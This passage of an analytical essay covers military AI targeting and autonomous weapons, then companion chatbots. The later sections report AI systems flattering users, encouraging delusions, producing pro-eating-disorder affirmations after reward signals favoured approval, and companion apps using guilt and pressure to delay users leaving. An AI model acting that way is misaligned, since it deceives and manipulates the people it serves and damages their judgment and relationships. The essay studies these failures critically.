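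Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). This is compatible with the review, because if the record listed the school as a military building, Maven could have processed it correctly and officers could still have trusted the result too much. Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. But better image recognition would not necessarily have corrected an old database entry.

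A casualty threshold wouldn't have helped much either, because it applies to expected civilian deaths. A planner who thinks a school is a naval building has no reason to include pupils in the estimate, so a strike like this could be approved even under a limit of zero.

How to treat old information was also a built-in choice. Under the 2015 instruction, an analyst without images less than 90 days old had to tell the commander about the added risk, but the commander, who might be in a hurry, could still attack. The military could instead settle the matter beforehand by having its software reject any fixed target that nobody had checked recently. Some genuine targets would then escape or be attacked later, and analysts would have more work at the start of a war.

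A hard stop also needs people to do the checking. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection teams by about 90%. According to Michigan Public, these teams help draw up lists of places not to attack, including schools. An official told NPR (2026) that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had only one person left working on civilian casualties.

The US government had not directly accepted blame by early July, according to AP (2026), although an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. By June, the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

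### Whether a lawful limit is enough

Armed forces usually defend their settings by saying that they are lawful. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The law of war permits attacks that respect distinction and proportionality and follow feasible precautions.
2. The system's settings keep attacks within those rules.
3. In war, an attack that the law permits is morally acceptable.

The settings are therefore justified. Whether a machine may decide to kill is a separate question, because the argument is also meant to cover systems with human approval.

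The second premise wrongly equates a casualty threshold with the legal test. If the limit is 15, a strike expected to kill 14 civilians in order to kill one low-ranking fighter stays below it but may well be disproportionate. A strike expected to kill 16 civilians in order to stop an attack on a city exceeds the limit but may be lawful. An officer can use a threshold to decide when to ask for approval, but somebody still has to judge each attack. The premise also depends on correct information, as Minab shows.

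The third premise has some merit. Enemies who disagree about almost everything else can accept the same law, and soldiers under fire can't work out a moral theory. A rule everybody knows may protect civilians better than a subtler principle that each side interprets in its own favour.

But the law doesn't determine why the limit is 15 rather than 2. Gersten said the American limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. Abraham's sources put the Israeli limit for someone of even lower rank at 15 or 20. The same rule of proportionality binds both countries, so either one of them broke it or it allows a very wide range of limits. If it does allow that range, the law rules out the worst limits, but whoever chooses a lawful one still owes the people living near the targets a reason.

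The armed forces mostly review themselves. Commanders and military lawyers can check a strike beforehand, and the military usually investigates afterwards. The New York Times obtained the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the air war in the Middle East. In one case, the "heavy object" that a man had been seen dragging into an ISIS position turned out to be a child. None of the deadly failures the newspaper described led to a finding of wrongdoing. An honest mistake can be lawful, but if reviewers look only for wrongdoing, they can leave unchanged a threshold or database that keeps producing such mistakes. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent assessment, argues for better reviews after strikes partly because they help the military learn.

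The Minab inquiry had stalled by the summer. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that the case had been with a military command for months and that leaders had delayed ordering a standard review of the intelligence. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Without those findings, outsiders can't tell whether the military has changed how its systems handle old records, or who, if anyone, will be held responsible for the strike.

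## Whether a machine may make the decision to kill

Human officers approved the strike on the Minab school and the strikes on people Lavender had marked. An autonomous weapon doesn't need that approval. Some critics doubt that such a weapon could follow the law of war, for example by telling a farmer from a fighter or noticing that a soldier has surrendered. Tests and field records could in principle settle that question. Other critics think a machine should never decide to kill anyone, even if it follows the law perfectly.

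George Orwell's essay *Looking Back on the Spanish War* describes a case that separates the two objections. Orwell could have shot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He didn't fire, partly because a man in that state looked like a fellow creature and not a "Fascist". The law of war allowed the shot, and a weapon that applied the law without error would have fired.

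### The dignity argument

*On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), compares killing in war with a court's judgment. He argues that a decision to take a life requires a person who can weigh the reasons for and against it, and that nobody can legitimately hand this authority to an automated process. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, put more weight on dignity in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be wrong in itself, even if they saved lives on average, and called for a moratorium on such weapons.

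Their reasoning combines into one argument:

1. A killing is permissible only if it rests on a judgment that recognises the victim as a person.
2. A machine can't make that judgment.
3. When an autonomous weapon attacks someone, the machine's processing replaces the judgment.

Machines may therefore not decide to kill.

The second premise seems easy to defend for a drone that compares heat and shape with a stored profile. It would be harder to defend for a future system that could describe the victim's family and explain why the death would be a loss. Heyns would probably still have objected, because he argued in his report that machines lack mortality as well as morality, and something that can't die may not understand what a person loses by being killed.

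Older weapons are a bigger problem for the argument. An artillery crew that shells a map square doesn't recognise anybody in it, and nobody recognises the person who steps on a mine. If the first premise requires someone to consider each victim individually, it implies that most of modern warfare is wrong. A pacifist could accept that, but most supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons don't want to ban artillery.

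They could weaken the premise, so that somebody only has to judge that an attack on these people, in this place and at this time, is justified. The artillery officer can meet that condition, but so can a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to destroy a column of tanks in an empty valley within the next ten minutes. The weaker premise mainly counts against weapons that roam widely or stay active for a long time. Someone who releases a weapon over a province for a month has judged the attack it makes in the third week only in very general terms.

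Robert Sparrow (2016), a philosopher who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, concedes in *Robots and Respect* that much depends on who does the killing. If the robot is the killer, nobody capable of respecting the victim decided to kill them. If soldiers are the killers and the robot is only their means, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention. Sparrow thinks convention is still enough to justify a ban. Conventions can matter a great deal, as they do in the treatment of the dead. But they differ between societies and change over time, which makes them a weaker basis for a ban than the claim that such weapons are evil in themselves.

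The victim might also prefer the machine. If soldiers clearing a village would kill ten civilians by mistake and an autonomous weapon would kill five, a villager who doesn't know who will die has a strong reason to choose the weapon. It seems odd to double the villager's risk in the name of their dignity. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has similarly argued that it makes little difference to people under attack whether a human or a machine selected them. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that some wrongs don't depend on what the victim prefers, but this reply is less convincing when the weapon would spare five people in one village than when the difference in deaths is small.

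The argument therefore gives a reason to be wary of weapons that select and attack people, but not a decisive one if they would clearly save many civilians. It barely applies to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, since the gun isn't selecting a person.

### The argument from better compliance

Ronald Arkin, whose ethical governor was meant to block unlawful attacks, thinks machines may eventually save civilian lives. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that soldiers break the law of war partly out of fear, anger and a wish for revenge. A machine feels none of these. It also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has confirmed the target, even if waiting gets it destroyed. If it could identify targets as well as soldiers do, it should harm fewer civilians, which would give an army a moral reason to use it.

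Arkin's evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted to mistreating noncombatants. Stress can also distort perception. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

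There is much less evidence about the machines. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so some drones carry software that steers them the last stretch to a target the pilot has already picked. Kateryna Bondar (2025) of CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. That is a large military gain, but the estimate doesn't cover civilian deaths. It also doesn't show how well a machine would judge whom to attack, because a human still chooses the target. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few places, but they are not yet in wide use.

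An earlier case, from Libya in 2020, is also inconclusive. UN investigators reported that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that could attack without a data link to its operator. They did not establish that it had killed anyone in an attack that no human had chosen.

Russian drone attacks on civilians around the Ukrainian city of Kherson bear more directly on Arkin's argument. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that the attacks had killed almost 150 people and amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. The pilots could see their victims through the drones' cameras and chose to attack them. A well-designed machine might not have attacked a person on a bicycle. Human control did not protect these victims, which is a problem for the dignity argument because it relies on human judgment.

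However, the commission found that the attacks were part of a coordinated policy. An army with such a policy would not install software that blocks it. Arkin's argument applies only to soldiers whose crimes violate their orders. When the orders themselves are criminal, autonomous weapons could make things worse, because human soldiers sometimes disobey or report what they have seen.

The argument also compares civilian deaths per attack rather than total civilian deaths. If a weapon halves the civilian deaths per strike but the army strikes three times as often, total deaths rise by half. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, expressed a similar worry in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill and to go to war.

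Nobody has published figures that compare civilian deaths from autonomous weapons with those from soldiers in similar fighting. Waymo's crash record shows what such evidence could look like, but an army at war lacks some of a car company's reasons to keep count. Until armies publish comparable records, Arkin's claim is a plausible hypothesis about machines that don't exist yet. Arkin has accepted some of these points and supported a moratorium on the weapons until they can meet legal standards.

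### What human control requires

Many governments want to avoid the choice between trusting the machine and banning it by keeping it under human control. Human control is the degree to which people understand, direct and can stop a system's use of force. A person whose approval is meant to provide it needs at least four things:

- Understanding: they know what the system can recognise, how it tends to fail and what it has based this proposal on.
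- Time: they have long enough to check the proposal against other information.
- Authority to refuse: they can say no without having to justify it more thoroughly than a yes, and without damaging their career.
- Ability to stop: they can call off the attack if the situation changes.

A decision can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. The officers who sometimes spent 20 seconds on a Lavender target had the power to refuse but hardly any time. A Ukrainian pilot may have studied the target for several minutes, but can't call off the drone once the link is gone. As with an artillery shell in flight, this matters little if the drone strikes a few seconds later, but it matters much more if the drone searches for another hour.

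People can control a weapon without approving each shot. They can limit beforehand what it may attack, where and for how long, and then supervise it. A crew defending a ship against a dozen missiles can't consider them one by one, and requiring the crew to try could get it killed.

#### How approval becomes a formality

Even someone with enough time and authority may simply accept what the machine proposes. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, those students noticed it about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, about 65% followed it, although they knew the gauges in front of them were reliable.

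An officer reviewing targets would usually take the task more seriously than a student in a simulator, but experiments with professional pilots found the same kinds of mistake. If ten of a system's 100 proposals were wrong and officers caught only 35% of the errors, as the students did, six or seven mistaken strikes would go ahead.

Training helps, but a little of it may do harm. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course that convinces officers of a system's accuracy could therefore make them worse at noticing its mistakes.

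During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. In one case, the system mistook a British jet for a missile aimed at the battery. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but its training and the apparent threat both pushed it to shoot.

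An outsider can roughly test whether officers really check a system's proposals by comparing how often the system is wrong with how often they refuse. If 10% of the proposals are wrong and officers refuse 1% of all proposals, at least nine out of ten errors get through. An army could also mix known false targets into the queue and count how many its officers reject. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays.

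### The American standard

The US military's rules for autonomous weapons have been in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* since 2012. The directive, last rewritten in January 2023, requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, and it avoids the phrase "human control".

The directive doesn't set a minimum for what counts as appropriate. American officials have defended this flexibility by arguing that the right level depends on the weapon and the setting, so a missile defence system may need less human involvement in each shot than a drone over a town. Judgment is also a looser requirement than control. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon, and then let the weapon select individual targets.

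Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the automation bias study, led the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision. He told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. According to the Department of Defense, the directive requires testing under realistic conditions, and the people who use a weapon must take appropriate care and obey the law of war. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

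A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop". The published text doesn't require this, and it allows fully autonomous weapons that meet its conditions. If the Pentagon does keep a human in every decision, it could stop without breaking the directive.

The directive also doesn't cover mines, which count as autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition, or systems that aren't weapons. So it doesn't seem to cover software that only proposes targets, like Maven, unless the Pentagon treats the software as part of a weapon. Stricter wording on autonomous weapons might have made no difference to the school in Minab.

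The policy is under revision. Besides the update itself, due within 90 days, the June 2026 order in White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* requires a review every year. The stated aim is to adopt AI in a way that respects the chain of command. In mid-August, a few weeks before the deadline, the official list in Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still showed the 2023 version with no changes. (The Department of War is the Pentagon's new name.)

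Gallego and other Democrats feared that the revision would weaken human involvement. Horowitz was less worried because he expects the military to want reliable weapons, but he still thought Congress should write the human role into law. A weapon can be reliable without human judgment, since it can consistently hit targets that nobody has thought about. A Senate draft of the annual defence bill would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS notes that the draft doesn't explain what that judgment would look like.

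American allies use similarly flexible language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, cites "appropriate human oversight" in a British military publication and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's principles. British doctrine does use the term "meaningful human control", but describes it as achieved through human involvement suited to the context. Two governments could accept any of these phrases and still disagree about whether a particular drone may choose its own targets.

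### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States tried to agree on something firmer in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties work by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, and a group of government experts will report in 2028. The parties did not agree that the instrument must ban or restrict anything, and they left open whether it will be binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the proposed rules could be optional.

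*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but gives a detailed account of the drafts. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the proposal had become a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by 3:30.

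#### Those who want a treaty

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the treaty negotiations. They wanted a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. More than 100 states, or 130 by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' count, favoured a new law because they think autonomous weapons raise problems that existing law wasn't written for. They also fear that the weapons will spread before they are regulated, and Brazil's ambassador complained in Geneva that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

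Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has proposed two bans, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on weapons that humans can't adequately understand, predict or control. The dignity argument supports the first ban, even for a very accurate weapon. The second rests on compliance with the law and would appeal to someone unconvinced by the dignity argument. Both would allow a predictable system that shoots down missiles.

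#### The United States and Russia

*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The United States has long argued that existing law already governs these weapons. In a 2018 paper for the same convention, it made a version of Arkin's argument, that better sensors and guidance could reduce harm to civilians, and said states shouldn't stigmatise the technology. It also has a clear military interest. ABC News describes both the United States and Russia as wanting more freedom to develop such weapons.

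The humanitarian reason would justify an exception for weapons that demonstrably protect civilians, but not opposition to all binding rules, because a treaty could require evidence of that protection. A better reason for caution about such rules is that inspectors might not be able to verify compliance, since a single software setting may determine whether a weapon waits for human approval.

Russia opposed any negotiations. It blocked the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Its delegation reportedly said informally that it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiate. In earlier submissions, Russia argued that humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to keep humans in control. Under that standard, a state could count almost any arrangement as human control, including a commander's decision to switch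 the weapon on.

#### The compromise

According to Stanciuc, EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol. Supporters of a treaty softened their position in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

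They may have kept the talks going, but Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding text in 2028. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. A group of states did this after talks under the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines. They negotiated the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outside the convention, and more than 160 countries eventually joined. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states moved to leave because they feared a Russian attack.

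## Comfort, honesty and attachment in companion chatbots

Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening chose to do so, and may pay for the service, whereas people who live near a military target and pedestrians in front of a self-driving car never agreed to the risk. The harm is also harder to see than a crash or an air strike. A user can become lonelier, or more certain of being right in a quarrel, without any event that the company would record as a failure.

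People who decide how a companion chatbot behaves face several conflicts. A comforting reply may be untrue. A design that keeps people talking may leave them less able to manage without the chatbot. Limits that protect a fifteen-year-old or someone in crisis also restrict an adult who wants a romance with the chatbot.

### How a chatbot gets its manner

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to continue text, then trains it on examples of good replies. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, and the training process scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The company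 decides how much each signal counts.

OpenAI also publishes rules for its models' behaviour, the Model Spec. A model learns to follow these rules through training, so it can learn them badly. The company then adds a persona through hidden instructions (the "system prompt"), or the user picks one from a menu of characters. Many chatbots also keep a memory of earlier conversations, so they can ask about a user's sick mother a week later.

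Business measures affect how companion chatbots handle comfort, honesty and attachment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, all of which bring in more when people stay longer. A company that tests two versions on its users and keeps whichever one they use more has built in a preference for engagement.

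### How rewarding approval produces flattery

Suppose a user has quit a steady job to sell candles and asks a chatbot what it thinks. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the company's main reward signal and 0.5 on expected user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

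flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

The flattering reply scores higher once *w* exceeds one third, so raising *w* from 0.3 to 0.4 would reverse which reply training rewards in this conversation and others like it. This can happen without anyone deciding that honesty matters less, because adding a new approval signal reduces the weight on the existing signals.

Something like this happened to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI was preparing an update with several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI now believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases the model's memory of the user made the flattery worse, though OpenAI has no evidence that memory generally does this.

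The update looked good in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

The new version of ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg, in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT's replies included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". OpenAI changed the hidden instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using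 ChatGPT each week at the time.

The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy. The rule had little effect because the training rewarded something else and nobody was measuring whether the model followed it. An outsider who read only the published rules would have misjudged how ChatGPT behaved. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when users like the new version.

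OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. A thumbs-up records how a user feels on reading a reply, but not whether the advice still looks good a month later or what the user's husband or sister thought of it.

### Comfort against truth

The version OpenAI withdrew was an extreme case of a common fault, sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human respondents did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in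 the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

In an experiment from Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These are stated intentions after a single conversation, and the study doesn't show how many friendships suffered. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, so a company that trains on such ratings will tend to make the problem worse.

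Another of the experiments suggests that comfort and truth conflict less than they seem to. It varied both the content and the tone of the replies, making some warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The harm came from the chatbot agreeing with people, so a chatbot could be kind and still tell someone that they owe their sister an apology.

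Comfort and honesty still conflict in some cases. Someone whose father died last night may ask whether calling the ambulance sooner would have saved him, and the honest answer could be "possibly". A considerate friend might talk about how hard it was to know at the time, which is true and less cruel. Choosing which truths to emphasize is easier to defend than affirming a falsehood, and may be enough for most grieving users.

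Someone with delusions may experience anything short of agreement as rejection. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025) tested how then-current models, such as GPT-4o, behave in a therapist's role. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and encouraged delusional thinking, probably because of their sycophancy. The paper concluded that such models should not replace therapists. The tested models are now old, but the larger and newer ones among them had the same problems, which is a reason not to assume that greater capability alone has fixed them.

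Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College for mental health treatment, on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned each person to the chatbot or a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 people used Therabot, and symptoms among those with depression fell by 51% on average. Participants said they could trust it about as much as they would a human professional.

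The chatbot's own effect was smaller than the 51%, since people often improve somewhat while they wait for treatment. Therabot's users did improve more than people on the waiting list, but that comparison can't separate the effect of its therapeutic techniques from the effect of regular attention. The result is still encouraging, and it doesn't contradict Moore and colleagues. They looked for dangerous replies and didn't measure whether patients got better, so both findings could be true if a chatbot helps most of its users and harms a few.

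The result also doesn't transfer to ordinary companion chatbots. Heinz and colleagues warn that these can be highly engaging, but that nobody has trained or evaluated them to treat clinical symptoms (quoted in Psychiatric News, *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, 2025).

### Engagement against independence

Researchers find it hard to tell whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising or dependence in the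 revised analysis. People who used the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in. Since they chose how much to use it, the trial can't show that the extra use caused the harm.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of design in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a "steering vector" that adjusted its warmth. The settings ranged from cold and formal to one in which the model claimed feelings and experiences and expressed a personal interest in the user. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

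In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and scored about 6 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. The warm versions briefly improved people's mood but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health after a month.

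The researchers report that 23% of all participants, including those with a cold chatbot, showed signs of dependency, meaning that they grew to like the chatbot less but want it more. Some of them were probably counted by chance, because the researchers sorted people by whether two noisy measures rose or fell. Warmth produced one extra case for every 23 people, which implies rates of roughly 21% with cold versions and 25% with warm ones. The evidence is stronger for people who talked to a warm chatbot about emotional matters, which is how most people would use a companion. That combination produced one extra case for every 11 people.

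Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderately warm setting of about 0.5, on a dial that ran from −1 to +1. The warmest version put people off. A company that tuned its chatbot only for appeal would therefore end up close to the setting that creates the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues put the median model released in 2025 at 0.28, and models had been getting warmer each year. Giving the chatbot a memory made little difference to most outcomes.

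*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who used chatbots intensively spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The researchers think chatbots may be displacing human company. But they measured all three things at the same time, so users might equally have lost touch with friends first and then turned to the app. The estimated effect of chatbot use on well-being through lost company was also very small, at about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of chatbot use.

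Other findings count against describing companions as addictive. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies, which found that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

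The average user therefore probably suffers little harm. But Kirk and colleagues found no lasting benefit either, which weakens the case for encouraging people to stay longer than they want to.

Some apps do encourage this. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations on each app, it chatted for four turns and then said goodbye. They counted the replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to delay the exit. These made up 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The study can't show whether the other companies designed these farewells or their models picked them up in training. But Flourish shows that a company can avoid them, and any of the other companies that has read the study knows that its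 app produces them.

The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly varied its reply.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to tell | 98 | 3.60 |
| Pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
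| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 |

The researchers traced the extra messages mainly to curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. They also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A company that judges its chatbot by time spent could therefore count messages from annoyed customers as a success.

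### Taking a companion away

A company that makes its chatbot colder or shuts it down to avoid the possible risks of attachment may harm people who are already attached to it.

In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed the app's erotic roleplay. Shortly before, Italy's data protection authority had ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. De Freitas and colleagues note that users described something like grief over the removal. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of companion communities on Reddit, cites a news report that the company later restored the feature for some users. Replika is not an isolated case. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports that a new study found some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality.

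GPT-4o had a similar history, although OpenAI never sold it as a companion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after an outcry. Some of them had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Developers can still use it through OpenAI's API, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

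In a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. The percentage also doesn't measure how much losing the model would matter to each of them.

Keeping the old model available also has drawbacks. It takes engineers away from models that many more people use, and if the old model encourages delusions or dependence, every month of delay exposes its remaining users to that harm. The protests don't show whether GPT-4o was good for the people who missed it, since Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that people can want a chatbot more while getting less out of it. The distress of GPT-4o's users at losing it is still real, and it matters even if the company should never have encouraged the attachment.

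A company can therefore be right to withdraw a companion and still do it badly. Replika's users lost a feature that some had treated as part of a relationship. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice the second time, which is better than none but short for someone who has confided in the same model for a year. A longer warning, a copy of past conversations and a gradual change of personality would cost a company fairly little. If the model is dangerous to some users, the company could remove it for them at once and give the others more time.

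### The argument from consent

In its January announcement, OpenAI said it was working towards a version of ChatGPT for over-18s based on "treating adults like adults". A defender of companion chatbots could develop that thought as follows:

1. Adults may take risks with their own lives if they understand the risks and take them freely.
2. Adults who use companion chatbots know that they are talking to software, and choose to do it anyway.
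3. The risks fall on the users themselves.

A company therefore wrongs nobody by offering adults a chatbot that comforts them, flatters them and invites attachment.

There is a good case for letting adults use companion chatbots if they want to. A housebound widower who enjoys an evening chat with one shouldn't need a regulator's permission, and telling him to go and meet people may be useless. Adults are also free to spend their evenings in ways that are much worse for them.

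The third premise is mostly true of chatbots, unlike cars and weapons. But a flattering chatbot can also harm the people in its user's life. When someone comes away from a chat about a quarrel more convinced of being right and less willing to apologise, the other person is harmed too, without having agreed to anything.

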